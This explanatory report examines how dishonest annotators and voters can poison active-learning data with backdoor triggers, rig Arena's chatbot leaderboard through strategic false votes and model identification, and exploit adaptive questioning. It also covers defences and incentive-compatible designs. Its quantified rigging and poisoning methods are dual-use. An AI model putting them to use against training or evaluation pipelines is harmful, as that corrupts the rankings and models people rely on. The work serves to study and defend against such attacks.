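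Real annotators don't necessarily stop such attacks. In *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021), workers on Amazon's labelling platform gave 98.1% of the planted images the label the attacker wanted. The workers were labelling honestly, because the images looked like ordinary members of that class.

Honest labels can sometimes limit the damage. The attacker in *Adversarial Learning* planted one borderline example per round. On simple two-dimensional data, this lowered the learner's accuracy for about the first 15 questions, but accuracy recovered as honest labels near the boundary accumulated. On handwritten digits, uncertainty-based selection was the best method without an attack and the worst with one, while random selection still performed well under attack. Mixing uncertainty-based selection with another adaptive rule, which picks the examples expected to improve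 the model most, reduced the damage.

The paper suggests that false labels would probably have made the damage last. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, reports that the earlier attack by Miller and colleagues did rely on noisy or false labels for the planted examples. Someone who can both add examples and label them falsely is therefore more dangerous than someone who can do only one. A chatbot user who writes prompts and votes on the replies may be able to do both.

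### What changes for a rater

Most raters see an example only after the system has selected it. In *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Mendez (2025) tested how much it matters whether an attacker poisons images before or after selection. Images poisoned before selection enter the training data only if the rule picks them, while those poisoned afterward all enter it.

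Poisoning after selection was more effective and more consistent. With one kind of trigger on handwritten digits, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while the success rate of poisoning before selection fluctuated between about 60% and 100%. In another experiment in the thesis, the attack made most of its progress in the first five to ten rounds, which suggests that early answers should be checked most closely.

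Mendez considers access after selection less realistic, since outside attackers rarely control the chosen examples. Raters, however, have this access as part of their work. A rater is still weaker in one way, because the attacker in the thesis could alter the images, while a rater can change only the answer.

The thesis also shows a disadvantage of attacking after images have been selected. In some tests, the attacker could alter only selected images that already belonged to the target class. On a dataset of road signs with many classes, the rule often selected too few such images for the attack to work well. A dishonest rater has the same problem when few of the questions they receive are useful to answer falsely.

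When Zhi and colleagues adjusted their planted images to make the model less certain about them, the share that uncertainty-based selection picked rose from 29% to 89%. An ordinary rater can't alter the items directly and can influence the selection only through their answers, as in the halving search. In systems like the one Xu and colleagues built, though, a false answer can also change what enters the pool, because the system uses examples the rater has confirmed as prompts for new questions.

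## Can voters exploit the way a public leaderboard pairs its models?

Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes, is closer to an ordinary rater's situation than most classification experiments are. Anyone can take part, voters can't choose which models they compare, and some models appear more often than others. In simulations based on the site's voting records, adding false votes equal to about 1% of the total raised a chosen model by around ten places. Uneven pairing probably has more effect on how long an attacker must wait for a useful comparison than on how many false votes they need. But the false votes in these simulations never changed which pair came next, so the simulations are only indirect evidence about whether voters can steer the pairing.

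### How Arena picks its pairs

The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes its comparisons, or "battles". A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry score for each model, so the leaderboard is like a very simple reward model that scores whole systems instead of individual replies.

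Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe an adaptive rule for choosing pairs. It picks each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval around that pair's win rate:

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes on the pair so far and V is the estimated variance. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates to a set precision, compared with 6,800 for random selection. For the models' scores the saving was much smaller, at 16,400 votes against 17,200.

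A dishonest voter has little control over which models this rule pairs. A false vote raises n by one, just as an honest vote does, so lying can change the next pairing only through its effect on V.

Arena has since moved closer to equal exposure. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", though the site may show new and leading models more often. Arena said it makes these exceptions because new models need data quickly and visitors want to see the best ones. Some developers have objected to uneven exposure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), as quoted on Simon Willison's blog, says that its team's own open-weight model seemed to appear notably less often than proprietary ones. Arena replied that it favours the best models regardless of who makes them.

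Showing leading models more often is a mild form of adaptive selection, because votes decide which models lead. As with a bandit, false votes that push a model down could do more lasting harm than those that push one up. Arena reserves the right to retire a model when several developers offer cheaper models with better scores, and once a model is retired, honest voters can't restore its score. An attacker would probably have to lower a model's score a lot to get it retired.

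Arena also corrects the scores for uneven pairing by weighting each vote by the inverse of the pair's chance of appearing. If one pair is three times as likely to appear as another, each vote on it counts a third as much. This keeps the pairing rule from biasing scores when votes are honest, but it doesn't remove false votes.

### Why a vote between two models moves a third

Suppose a target model T is just behind a rival R, and a weaker model W is third. Each pair has had 100 battles. T and R have each won 50 of theirs, T has beaten W 60 times, and R has beaten W 62 times. A dishonest visitor then adds four votes for W over R. R's record against W becomes 62 wins out of 104, or 59.6%, and T overtakes R without being in any new battles. The visitor could also have put T ahead with three false votes for T over R.

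T's own score can change too, because Bradley–Terry scores are relative. If false votes raise W's score, T's wins against W count for more.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, connect this to the Borda count, in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. A voter can help their favourite by insincerely ranking its closest competitor last. Bradley–Terry rankings implicitly follow the Borda count, so they share this weakness.

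### Voting on every battle

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated attacks using about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models, without casting false votes on the live site. One kind of attacker lied only when the target model appeared, which would happen in about 1% of battles with the roughly 190 models on the site at the time. The other kind voted in every battle in whatever way most helped the target.

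In the main test, attackers knew which models they were comparing. Over 20,000 new battles, the target-only attackers raised the target by about 4 places on average, and those who voted on every battle raised it by about 10. The table compares the best-informed version of the second attack with a target-only attacker who abstained from all other battles.

| New battles | Places gained, target only | Places gained, every battle |
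|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

Min and colleagues conclude that voting on every battle is much more efficient, but this depends on whether one counts battles or false votes. If the site draws 129 models evenly, a given model appears in about 310 of 20,000 battles. The attacker who voted only on the target model's battles therefore gained 5 places with about 310 votes, while the attacker who voted on every battle cast up to 20,000 to gain 10. Some of those 20,000 votes would have matched an honest visitor's choice, but the target-only attack almost certainly needed far fewer false votes for each place gained. Voting on every battle is better for an attacker who can take part in only a limited number of battles.

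The gains also depend on the target. For 22 better-known models, voting on every battle gained only about 2 places on average, compared with about 1 for the target-only attacks. Fleisig and colleagues ran similar simulations on a smaller dataset, with about 100,000 votes and 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places. A rise of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes.

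Real voters have to guess which models they are looking at, but they can often guess correctly. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could recognise a target model's replies with more than 95% accuracy. When Min and colleagues hid the models' identities in half of the battles, attackers who voted on every battle still raised their target model by 4 to 6 places. Even 100,000 honest votes arriving at the same time reduced the attackers' gain by only about one place, probably because they were a small addition to the votes already on record.

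### What uneven pairing gives an attacker

Min and colleagues also varied how often the target appeared. The ranges below cover four versions of the target-only attack and two versions of voting on every battle.

| Target's chance of appearing, relative to even sampling | Change in places, target only | Change in places, every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3 to 0 | +5 to +6 |
| 30% | −2 to +2 | +6 to +7 |
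| 50% | −1 to +3 | +8 |
| 90% | +2 to +5 | +9 |

At 30% of the usual exposure, target-only voting gained at most two places, while voting on every battle still gained six or seven. Some target-only attacks backfired because the attacker voted for ties or at random whenever the target was absent, and those votes moved other models in the ranking.

In the top row, nearly 20,000 votes on other models raised the target by 5 or 6 places, about as much as the 310 votes on the target did in the earlier test. One vote on the target therefore had about the same effect as roughly 60 votes on other models.

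If exposure matters this much, a rule that shows new models or those with uncertain ratings more often should give more leverage to voters trying to raise or lower those models' rankings. This is an inference, because Min and colleagues set the pairing probabilities in advance, so the false votes couldn't change them.

Huang and colleagues counted battles and votes separately in their simulations, which helps to show what an attacker could gain by exploiting the pairing. Raising a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to go through about 206,000 battles to cast them. Models with fewer existing votes were usually easier to move. Pushing the top model, which had 14,514 votes, down one place took 557 votes, while pushing down the third-placed model, which had 77,509, took 3,125. Each attack needed votes equal to about 4% of the model's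 existing total, though this match is partly luck because the gaps between neighbouring models differ.

Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a new model before listing it. If an attacker added 40 false votes for an average model with 1,000 votes, its win rate would rise from 50% to about 52%. That increase is only slightly larger than ordinary sampling error, but it is enough to change the model's rank when scores are close. To cast those votes, the attacker would have to go through about 4,000 battles if the model appeared in 1% of them, but only about 800 if the site showed it five times as often.

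However, honest visitors also see the model five times as often, so it reaches 1,000 votes in a fifth of the time. The extra exposure helps an attacker who faces a limit on battles per account, but not one who supplies a fixed share of the site's traffic, because that attacker's share of the new model's votes stays the same. Both still need 40 false votes, and Arena's weighting doesn't change that because it reduces the weight of honest and false votes on the model alike.

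Some attacks need no false votes. Visitors to Arena write the prompts, so they can use a language in which their favourite model does unusually well and then vote honestly. Developers can also add models to the pool. When Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of a well-chosen existing model, some of the models they were trying to promote rose by as many as 15 places, although most gains were between one and seven. The copies added opponents that the promoted model usually beat and its rivals beat less often. Combining strategic prompts, added models and strategic votes could raise a model by up to 45 places.

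### When the attacker chooses the comparisons

In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a game between a ranker and an attacker who can choose which pairs to add. The ranker collects a stream of comparisons to recover the true order, and the attacker adds invented comparisons to that stream to put a chosen item first. The attacker sees only some of the comparisons so far and none of those to come. At each step, the attacker estimates the current ranking and adds the comparisons that should help most.

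The ranker keeps a random sample of the stream. Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough sample will closely reflect the mixture of honest and false comparisons, even if the honest source reacts to earlier data. Random sampling alone therefore doesn't protect against false comparisons, which make up about the same share of the sample as of the stream.

They tested the attack on two real datasets. In one, 94 people judged which of two photographs showed the older person, giving 8,017 comparisons of 30 images. The other contained 64,081 ballots from a 2002 Irish election, which the researchers converted into 652,817 comparisons of 14 candidates. On each dataset they tried three target rankings against two ranking methods, for 12 tests in all.

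| How the manipulator chose comparisons | Tests in which the chosen item came first |
|---|---|
| Planned from the data so far | 12 of 12 |
| Only wins for the chosen item, against random opponents | 6 of 12 |
| Random pairs, all answered in line with the target ranking | 0 of 12 |

In the election tests, the planned attack also reproduced the whole target ranking. With the photographs it controlled the winner but not the full order.

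The attack could involve thousands of added comparisons. The limit was about 4,000 in the photograph tests, half as many as the real annotators had supplied, and about 33,000 in the election tests, or 5% of the original number.

This manipulator adapts to the data, but the ranker's selection does not. The results show how much a manipulator gains by choosing the pairs, but visitors to Arena can't choose theirs.

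### How much manipulation the defences leave

Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes for a model that the existing scores give little chance of winning. When the filter removed only votes for models with less than a 10% chance, an attacker who voted on every battle still raised the target model by 9 or 10 places. With a 30% threshold, the gain fell to 6 or 7 places, but this stricter filter would also discard many honest votes. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, the filter discards every vote for the weaker model, so the stronger one appears to win every battle between them.

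Suspending users who made the same choice 100 times in a row worked better against one target-only attack, removing about 80% of its gain. Statistical tests for unusual voting patterns caught some attackers but missed others. In an early trial, Chiang and colleagues' test flagged 13 of 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, and 1 of 25 normal users. These users weren't trying to promote a particular model, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the test would catch someone who was.

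Other defences make each vote more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack on an unprotected site would cost about $440, mostly to train software that recognises the target. Chatbot Arena already had some protection, and the researchers worked with its developers to add more. If each account could take part in only 100 battles, raising the fifth-placed model to first would require more than 2,000 accounts. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per battle, or roughly $450,000 for the whole attack. This would be less of an obstacle for a company promoting its own model, because it can recognise that model more easily. Huang and colleagues doubt that any defence could stop a well-funded attacker who hired many people to vote. In January 2025, the site's operators knew of no attempts to manipulate the rankings.

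Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 it began applying its other filters more consistently, which changed the rankings very little. On its video leaderboard, members of a Discord community could previously vote on videos that other people had requested, which may have let them choose which comparisons to influence. Since the site moved to its current address, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

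## When does adaptive questioning give a self-interested rater a reason to misreport?

A strategic rater has a reason to answer falsely if earlier answers affect which questions come later and some of those questions are worth more to the rater than others. Economists who pay people for their choices face this problem, because a participant can lie early to get better offers later. Payment rules can remove most of the temptation, but they usually require more questions or weaken the reward for careful answers. They don't help with raters who care more about the final model than the money, and who have a reason to lie even when the questions are fixed.

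### A lie that pays

*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) gives an example in which an economist asks two questions to learn how likely a participant thinks each of two events is, such as rain or dry weather tomorrow. The first question offers a choice between $1 if it rains and $1 if it stays dry. A participant who bets on dry weather presumably thinks it is more likely, so the economist makes that bet less attractive to find out how much more likely. After a dry choice, the second question offers $1.50 for rain or $0.75 for dry. After a rain choice, it offers $0.75 for rain or $1.50 for dry. At the end, the economist picks one of the two questions at random and pays the participant according to their choice on that question.

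Suppose the participant thinks there is a 30% chance of rain and cares only about the average payout.

| | Honest first answer (dry) | False first answer (rain) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payout, question 1 | $0.70 | $0.30 |
| Best choice in question 2 | $0.75 if dry | $1.50 if dry |
| Expected payout, question 2 | $0.525 | $1.05 |
| Average of the two | $0.61 | $0.675 |

The lie costs 40 cents on the first question and gains more than 52 cents on the second. If a participant believes the chance of rain is r and the chance of dry weather is d, honesty earns 7d/8 and lying earns (r + 3d/2)/2, so lying is better when r/d is more than 1/4. Echenique and Prasad consider ratios up to 1/2 to keep the calculation simple, so their range runs from a 20% to a 33% chance of rain. By the same reasoning, lying also pays from there up to 50%, and by symmetry from 50% to 80%. Only participants who are very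 confident about the weather, or who think the two events are equally likely, have no reason to lie.

A single false answer gives the economist the wrong belief. The first choice suggests that rain is more likely than not, and the second suggests that it is less than twice as likely as dry weather, so the economist puts the chance of rain between 50% and 67%. The participant answers the second question sincerely because they collect the gain there.

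If the economist fixes the second question in advance, the first answer can affect only the first payout. Lying would then lose the participant an average of 20 cents, whatever the second question is. So the motive to lie in this example comes entirely from adaptive selection. Under adaptive selection, paying out only the second choice would strengthen that motive, because lying would double the participant's expected payout at no cost.

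### Holding out for a better offer

Economists often measure attitudes to risk with a price list. Suppose a participant is asked seven times to choose between a lottery ticket with a three-in-eight chance of $80 and a sure amount, which rises from $10 to $70 in steps of $10. The amount at which the participant switches from the ticket to the money shows what the ticket is worth to them. If everyone answers all seven questions and the economist pays out one answer at random, nobody gains by lying.

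A quicker method is to raise the offer until the participant accepts, then stop. Suppose a participant values the ticket at its average payout of $30. If they accept $30 and the economist pays out one of the three questions at random, they get something worth $30 to them either way. If they hold out for $40, they have a one-in-four chance of getting $40 and otherwise keep the ticket, for an average of $32.50. Holding out for $70 raises the average to about $35.70.

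Echenique and Prasad show that the economist can sometimes infer the true value from the misreport. They make the chance of receiving the accepted amount fall steeply as the amount rises. Participants then gain by holding out for one more step but not two, so someone who values the ticket at $30 stops at $40. The economist can correct for this and use the stopping point to place the true value within a range two steps wide.

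For this correction to work with people who are neutral or averse to risk, the chance has to fall by more than half with each step, so someone who accepts $70 would receive it less than 2% of the time. The published proof, which covers a wider range of tastes, requires an even steeper fall. The usual rule of paying out one question at random doesn't lower the chance steeply enough. Under a standard model of risk aversion, someone who values the ticket at $20 would also hold out for $70, so the economist couldn't distinguish them from the person who values it at $30. The correction also assumes that everyone works out the most profitable lie, so it would understate an honest participant's value, although only by about one step.

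The halving search is open to the same manipulation. It starts at $40, and an honest participant with a value of $30 accepts. The search then offers $20, which they refuse, and $30, which leaves them indifferent. If the economist pays out one of these three questions at random, the participant's outcome is worth about $33 on average. The participant can again do better with only one false answer. If they refuse the $40, the next offers are $60 and $50, and they accept both. The average rises to about $47, and the economist concludes that the ticket is worth $50 to them.

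Echenique and Prasad fix this by making the payment depend only on the amount at which the search ends. The participant receives that amount with the same steeply falling chance as before, and otherwise gets the ticket. The questions that led to that amount don't affect the payment, so the economist can use the halving search, which needs three questions instead of up to seven. Paying out the last choice wouldn't work, because everyone would steer the search to $70.

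### How many extra questions honesty requires

Some adaptive methods give participants no reason to lie. Echenique and Prasad describe one that keeps a current favourite and compares it with each remaining option in turn. The winner of each comparison becomes the new favourite, and the participant receives the final one. A false answer can only eliminate something the participant would have preferred. However, the method has to go through every option, and learning someone's beliefs about n possible events with an error of at most ε takes on the order of (n/ε)ⁿ options. For three events and an error of one percentage point, that is about 27 million.

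Their main theorem concerns a much faster method for learning beliefs. It uses bets based on the spherical scoring rule, which turns a belief into payouts by dividing each probability by the length of the vector of probabilities. For someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of dry weather, the matching bet pays about $0.92 if it stays dry and $0.39 if it rains, so it is worth $0.76 to them on average. The bet for a 50% belief is worth $0.71 to them, and the one for a 90% belief is worth $0.73. Everyone does best with the bet that matches their own belief, and bets for nearby beliefs are almost as good.

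The method works as follows:

1. Keep every belief that fits the answers so far.
2. Draw a random dividing line through these beliefs and pick one belief from each side.
3. Ask the participant to choose between the two matching bets, and discard the beliefs that the answer rules out.
4. After the last question, pay out the bet the participant chose.

By the last question, only beliefs close to the one the participant has professed remain, so both bets on offer suit an honest participant almost perfectly. A participant who has lied has to choose between the same kind of bets, which suit someone with different beliefs.

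The theorem says that, leaving out a constant factor,

n^(3/2) × log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ))

questions are enough to learn an honest participant's belief to within ε and, with high probability, to keep the gain from any lie below τ. As the method becomes more accurate, there is also less to gain by lying, because the bound on that gain shrinks with the square of the error.

A simple halving search on each event takes about n × log(n/ε) questions but is easy to manipulate. Giving the rater a reason to be honest therefore multiplies the number of questions by about √n × log n, again ignoring constants. That factor is roughly 2 for three events and 46 for a hundred. Echenique and Prasad call the increase subpolynomial, but √n is a power of n, so the increase could matter for problems with many unknowns. Halving the permitted error still adds only a fixed number of questions.

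The guarantee also depends on conditions that may not hold for raters. Each participant's answers must fit a single belief, so one careless answer could rule out the truth, as in the halving search. The participant must also care only about the payout, but a malicious rater might willingly give up a few cents. Finally, the economist must be able to observe the next day's weather and pay out the bet, and no similar event settles which of two chatbot replies is better.

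### Raters who care about the final model

A rater may also lie to make the model suit their own taste, whatever they are paid. Kleine Buening and colleagues study this motive with fixed comparisons. They measure how well a rater does by the score that the rater's true reward function gives the final policy. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can do better on average by answering according to a different reward function, whatever the other raters do.

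One of their examples has two raters and two styles of reply. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Style A scores 1/2 on both features, and style B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 3/4, so a system that maximises the total picks A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A appears to be worth nothing to them. Its apparent total falls to 1/2, and the system picks B. The first rater's benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the second rater's falls from 1/2 to 0.

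Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by misreporting, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. Collecting more data doesn't raise this limit. The proof uses the classic result in voting theory that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater can be terrible for everyone else, and the two fixed options may both be poor.

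They therefore propose a rule that is only approximately strategyproof:

1. Fit a separate set of reward weights for each rater, with a margin of error around it.
2. Take the median of the raters' weights for each feature, allowing for every value within those margins.
3. Choose the policy that scores best under the least favourable of the resulting medians.

The median limits the benefit of exaggeration. If five raters give length weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the median is 0.3. If the last rater claims a weight of 9 instead, the median stays at 0.3, whereas the average rises from 0.38 to 2.

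Under this rule, the bound on how much a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons they answer, so four times as many comparisons halve it. As more raters join, the loss from using the median instead of the average shrinks, but the bound on estimation error grows. If the number of raters doubles, each must answer four times as many comparisons to keep the error bound constant, which means eight times as many answers in total.

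The guarantees require rewards that are linear in known features and a policy that can adjust each feature independently. A language model may not be able to do that, since more detailed replies tend to be longer.

Adaptive selection would also create a problem for the bound on a rater's gain, which depends on how well that rater's comparisons cover the possible policies. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that raters can't influence this coverage, because it depends on the comparisons and not on the answers. In an adaptive system the answers affect which comparisons are chosen, so the guarantee doesn't carry over. A rater might, for example, answer in a way that stops the system from asking about warmth. The system would then remain unsure how much that rater values warmth, and a cautious rule might avoid replies that rely on it.

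### Paying with influence

Instead of limiting each rater's influence, a system can give more influence to raters who prove accurate. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to do this over many rounds. In each round, every rater states the probability that the first of two replies is better, and the system combines these probabilities using a weight for each rater. It later learns from customers' experience which reply was in fact better. It then updates each rater's weight:

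new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α is a small number that sets how quickly the weights change.

The raters in this model want as much total weight as possible, and they get the most by reporting honestly. Someone who believes that the first reply has a 60% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.24 if they say 60%, 0.25 if they say 50%, and 0.40 if they say 100%. Hao and Duan prove that the gap between the system's total error and that of the best single rater grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. With a plain average, the gap can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

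The median also fails in this setting. If raters want the system to adopt their own report, they will all converge on the same number, whether or not anyone believes it. So although the median discourages raters who care about the outcome from exaggerating, it can encourage raters who care about influence to lie.

Hao and Duan's longer follow-up, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), applies the same update to questions such as whether a road is congested, which sensors can settle later. It also shows that several common ways of weighting raters reward lying. Methods that estimate the truth from the raters' own answers give more weight to those who agree with the majority, so raters do better by reporting what they expect others to say. Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, multiplies each rater's weight by an exponential function of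 their squared error, which rewards overconfidence. With a learning rate of 1 and one question, a rater who thinks "yes" is 80% likely would do best to report about 90%.

Under the new rule, if at most 5% of the verified answers are wrong, a rater's best report differs from their true belief by at most five percentage points. But many comparisons used to train chatbots have no verifiable answer, and Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks lack the kind of verification they rely on. Their simulated raters also had preset levels of accuracy, so the simulations don't test whether people would find a profitable lie.

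### Earning trust first

Reweighting lets a patient attacker answer accurately until their weight is high and then start lying. Hao and Duan prove that a more accurate newcomer will eventually overtake an established rater, however the established rater built up their weight. The time this takes grows with the logarithm of the initial gap in weight.

But it can last long enough to do damage. With five raters and 500 rounds, their formula sets α at about 0.053. Suppose the four honest raters have an average squared error of 0.25, as they would by always answering 50%, and the attacker makes almost no errors. After about 170 rounds, the attacker has ten times the weight of each honest rater, or 71% of the total. If the attacker then answers every question falsely with complete confidence, they keep more than half of the total weight for about 22 more rounds.

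An attacker who lies about a single topic may never lose their influence. With 20 questions per round, one completely false answer adds at most 0.05 to the attacker's average squared error. If the other 19 answers are accurate, the attacker's error is still much smaller than the honest raters', so the attacker's relative weight keeps rising.

This strategy works only if the attacker is more accurate than the honest raters, because if all raters are equally accurate, the attacker can't gain more weight than the others. Hao and Duan's proof of honesty doesn't cover this strategy, since it assumes that raters want weight for its own sake. A rater who wants to use that weight to change the model may be willing to give up some of it.

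A version for limited budgets asks only one rater per round, chosen with probability proportional to their weight. In a simulation with five raters, the system eventually chose the most accurate one nearly 80% of the time. An attacker who reached that position would answer about that share of the questions, with no other answers to outvote them in those rounds. The attacker's earlier accurate answers would change who gets the later questions, even if the questions themselves are fixed.

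### Do people really game adaptive questions?

The available evidence suggests that few participants in economic experiments misreport to game adaptive questioning. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* presents a method that picks each question for how informative it is expected to be, given the participant's earlier answers. *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) reports that work on DOSE and a similar method called BROAD found such gaming to be quite rare.

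Agranov and colleagues faced the same issue in an experiment in which 300 people made choices about money for themselves and others. Some early answers determined the amounts offered later. The researchers considered manipulation very unlikely because the questions came in a partly random order and several arithmetic steps hid the link between them. The estimated attitudes to risk and delay also resembled those in earlier studies. This evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't compare the adaptive questions with a version in which lying couldn't benefit participants.

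People do seem to misreport to influence what comes next when they can easily see the effect of their answers. Most participants in a study by Colella and colleagues successfully exaggerated to guide an algorithm that showed them its current estimate. Hao and Duan cite research finding that a substantial number of workers on Amazon's labelling platform gave false answers to screening questions about their background, experience or equipment to get better-paid tasks. A screening question is a very simple adaptive design, and its effect on later pay is obvious.

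Complicated selection rules may therefore protect a system for a while, but this protection is weaker than giving raters no incentive to lie. The experiment by Agranov and colleagues took about 25 minutes. Professional raters may work on the same system for months and compare notes with colleagues, which gives them more opportunity to learn which answers benefit them.

### Choosing the paid question beforehand

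An experimenter can remove the incentive by choosing the question that will count for payment before the session begins. In one method that Agranov and colleagues describe, the experimenter lists every question that an adaptive session could include and draws one at random. If the participant answered that question during the session, the experimenter pays out that choice. If not, the participant answers it at the end.

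The weather example has three possible questions: the first and the two versions of the second. Suppose each is equally likely to be the paid one. The participant who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain now expects to earn about $0.76 by answering honestly and $0.625 by lying on the first question. The lie still changes the second question they see, but it can't change which question pays. If the draw picks the version they didn't see, they can choose their preferred bet at the end.

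This method can weaken the reward for careful answers when there are many possible questions. A halving search that asks ten questions has 1,023 possible questions, so an evenly random draw would pick one the participant had already answered only about 1% of the time. Answering honestly would still be the participant's best strategy, but a careless answer would reduce the expected payoff only slightly. The experimenter can give questions that are likely to be asked a higher chance of being drawn, as long as the draw happens before the first answer.

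### When raters get a flat fee

A rater who is paid the same amount whatever they answer can't steer towards better-paid questions, so they no longer gain anything from the weather and price-list lies. But a flat fee also gives the rater no financial reason to think carefully. Unless the team checks the work, raters earn the most per hour by answering quickly and carelessly.

In an adaptive system, how raters are paid affects whether they have a reason to misreport. If they are paid per comparison and the system stops asking once it is confident, they could earn more by answering inconsistently. If they are paid a fixed amount per session, they could give whatever answers lead to fewer or easier questions. Giving each rater a fixed number of comparisons of similar length would remove both incentives. Bonuses for agreeing with other raters, or later assignments that depend on such agreement,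 could again give raters a reason to report what they expect the majority to say.

A flat fee doesn't affect a rater's interest in the final model. Someone who wants a chatbot to favour their employer's products or their political views gains from a false answer even if it doesn't raise their pay. Adaptive selection may also let them influence which comparisons other raters see, whereas with fixed comparisons they can only distort the answers. Neither the payment rules nor the strategyproof rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues covers raters who have both an interest in the model and this influence over the comparisons.

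## Can adaptive questioning be made to tolerate as many lies as random questioning?

In the settings that theorists have worked out, adaptive questioning can tolerate as many lies as random questioning, and sometimes more. A system that chooses its questions as it goes can return to a doubtful answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. Most of the adaptive systems that a few lies can ruin, such as the halving search, never go back. Repairing them takes extra questions, and most of the proofs assume that the developer knows a limit on the number of lies.

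### Twenty questions with a liar

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking any yes-or-no questions they like. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, worked out how many lies the questioner can tolerate and still identify the object with certainty. The limit depends on the rules the liar must follow.

| Rule for the liar | Share of lies the questioner can survive |
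|---|---|
| Sees every question before answering any | Less than 1/4 |
| Answers one question at a time, with a limit on the total number of lies | Less than 1/3 |
| Answers one question at a time, and must stay within the limit at every moment | Less than 1/2 |

Below each limit, the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of objects. Above it, no number of questions is enough once there are more than a few objects. Adaptive questioning therefore raises the tolerable share of lies from a quarter to a third.

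The limit of a quarter comes from pairs of objects that are hard to tell apart. Each object has its own list of true answers. If there are many objects, at least two have lists that differ on only about half of the questions. If the liar lies on half of those, which is a quarter of the total, both objects fit the answers equally well.

If only two objects were still in contention, an adaptive questioner would spend the remaining questions telling them apart, so the liar's best response is to keep three in contention. Any question that splits three objects splits them two against one, so the liar can always give an answer that is false for at most one of them. Over q questions, the three objects together then need at most q lies. If one of them needs more than q/3, it drops out. That leaves fewer than 2q/3 lies for the other two, which the liar can divide so that neither needs more than q/3,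 and the questioner can't tell which of the two is right.

The last rule stops the liar from concentrating lies at the start, where they did so much damage to the halving search. With a limit of 40%, for example, the first two answers have to be true. A developer can come close to enforcing this rule, except in the first few answers, by assigning questions to raters at random, because the share of false answers so far usually stays near the share of liars in the pool.

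### How going back exposes a lie

*On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) describes a strategy that shows why returning to earlier answers helps. Suppose the object is a number, and the questioner can ask whether it is in a given range.

1. Ask whether the number is in one half of the current range. If the answer is yes, move to that half.
2. If the answer is no, ask about the other half. If the answer is yes, move there.
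3. If the answer is no to both, these two answers contradict the one that led to the current range. Discard all three and go back to the previous range.

Every discarded set of three contains at least one lie, so discarding removes at most two true answers for each lie. If fewer than a third of the answers are lies, some true ones are always left over, and enough questions will lead to the right number.

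In the halving example, the liar's first answer placed w above 0.5, although w was 0.30. This strategy would next ask whether w is between 0.5 and 0.75, and then whether it is between 0.75 and 1. Honest raters would answer no to both, and the search would start again after three wasted questions.

A system that collects comparisons can't ask about any range it likes. In that example, it can only ask whether w is above or below some x. Dhagat and colleagues prove that this is enough. Their version for such questions tests the ends of the current range again, and it finds one of N numbers with

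8 × log₂N / (1 − 3r)²

questions, where r is the share of lies. For 1,024 possible values and 990 questions, it always finds the right value despite as many as 236 lies. When the halving search spent the same 990 questions on asking everything 99 times, 50 lies were enough to mislead it. With about 1,000 random questions, 226 lies were enough to move the estimate from 0.30 to 0.75.

A fixed list of the same kind of question has to be far longer than the adaptive strategy's if the liar can see it beforehand and the questioner needs an exact answer. Only one question separates any two neighbouring values, so the liar can concentrate on that question. To survive k lies, the list has to include every dividing point 2k + 1 times. For 1,024 values and 100 lies, that requires 205,623 questions, whereas the adaptive strategy needs 500. The difference is smaller if a rough answer is enough, because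 moving the estimate a long way still takes many lies.

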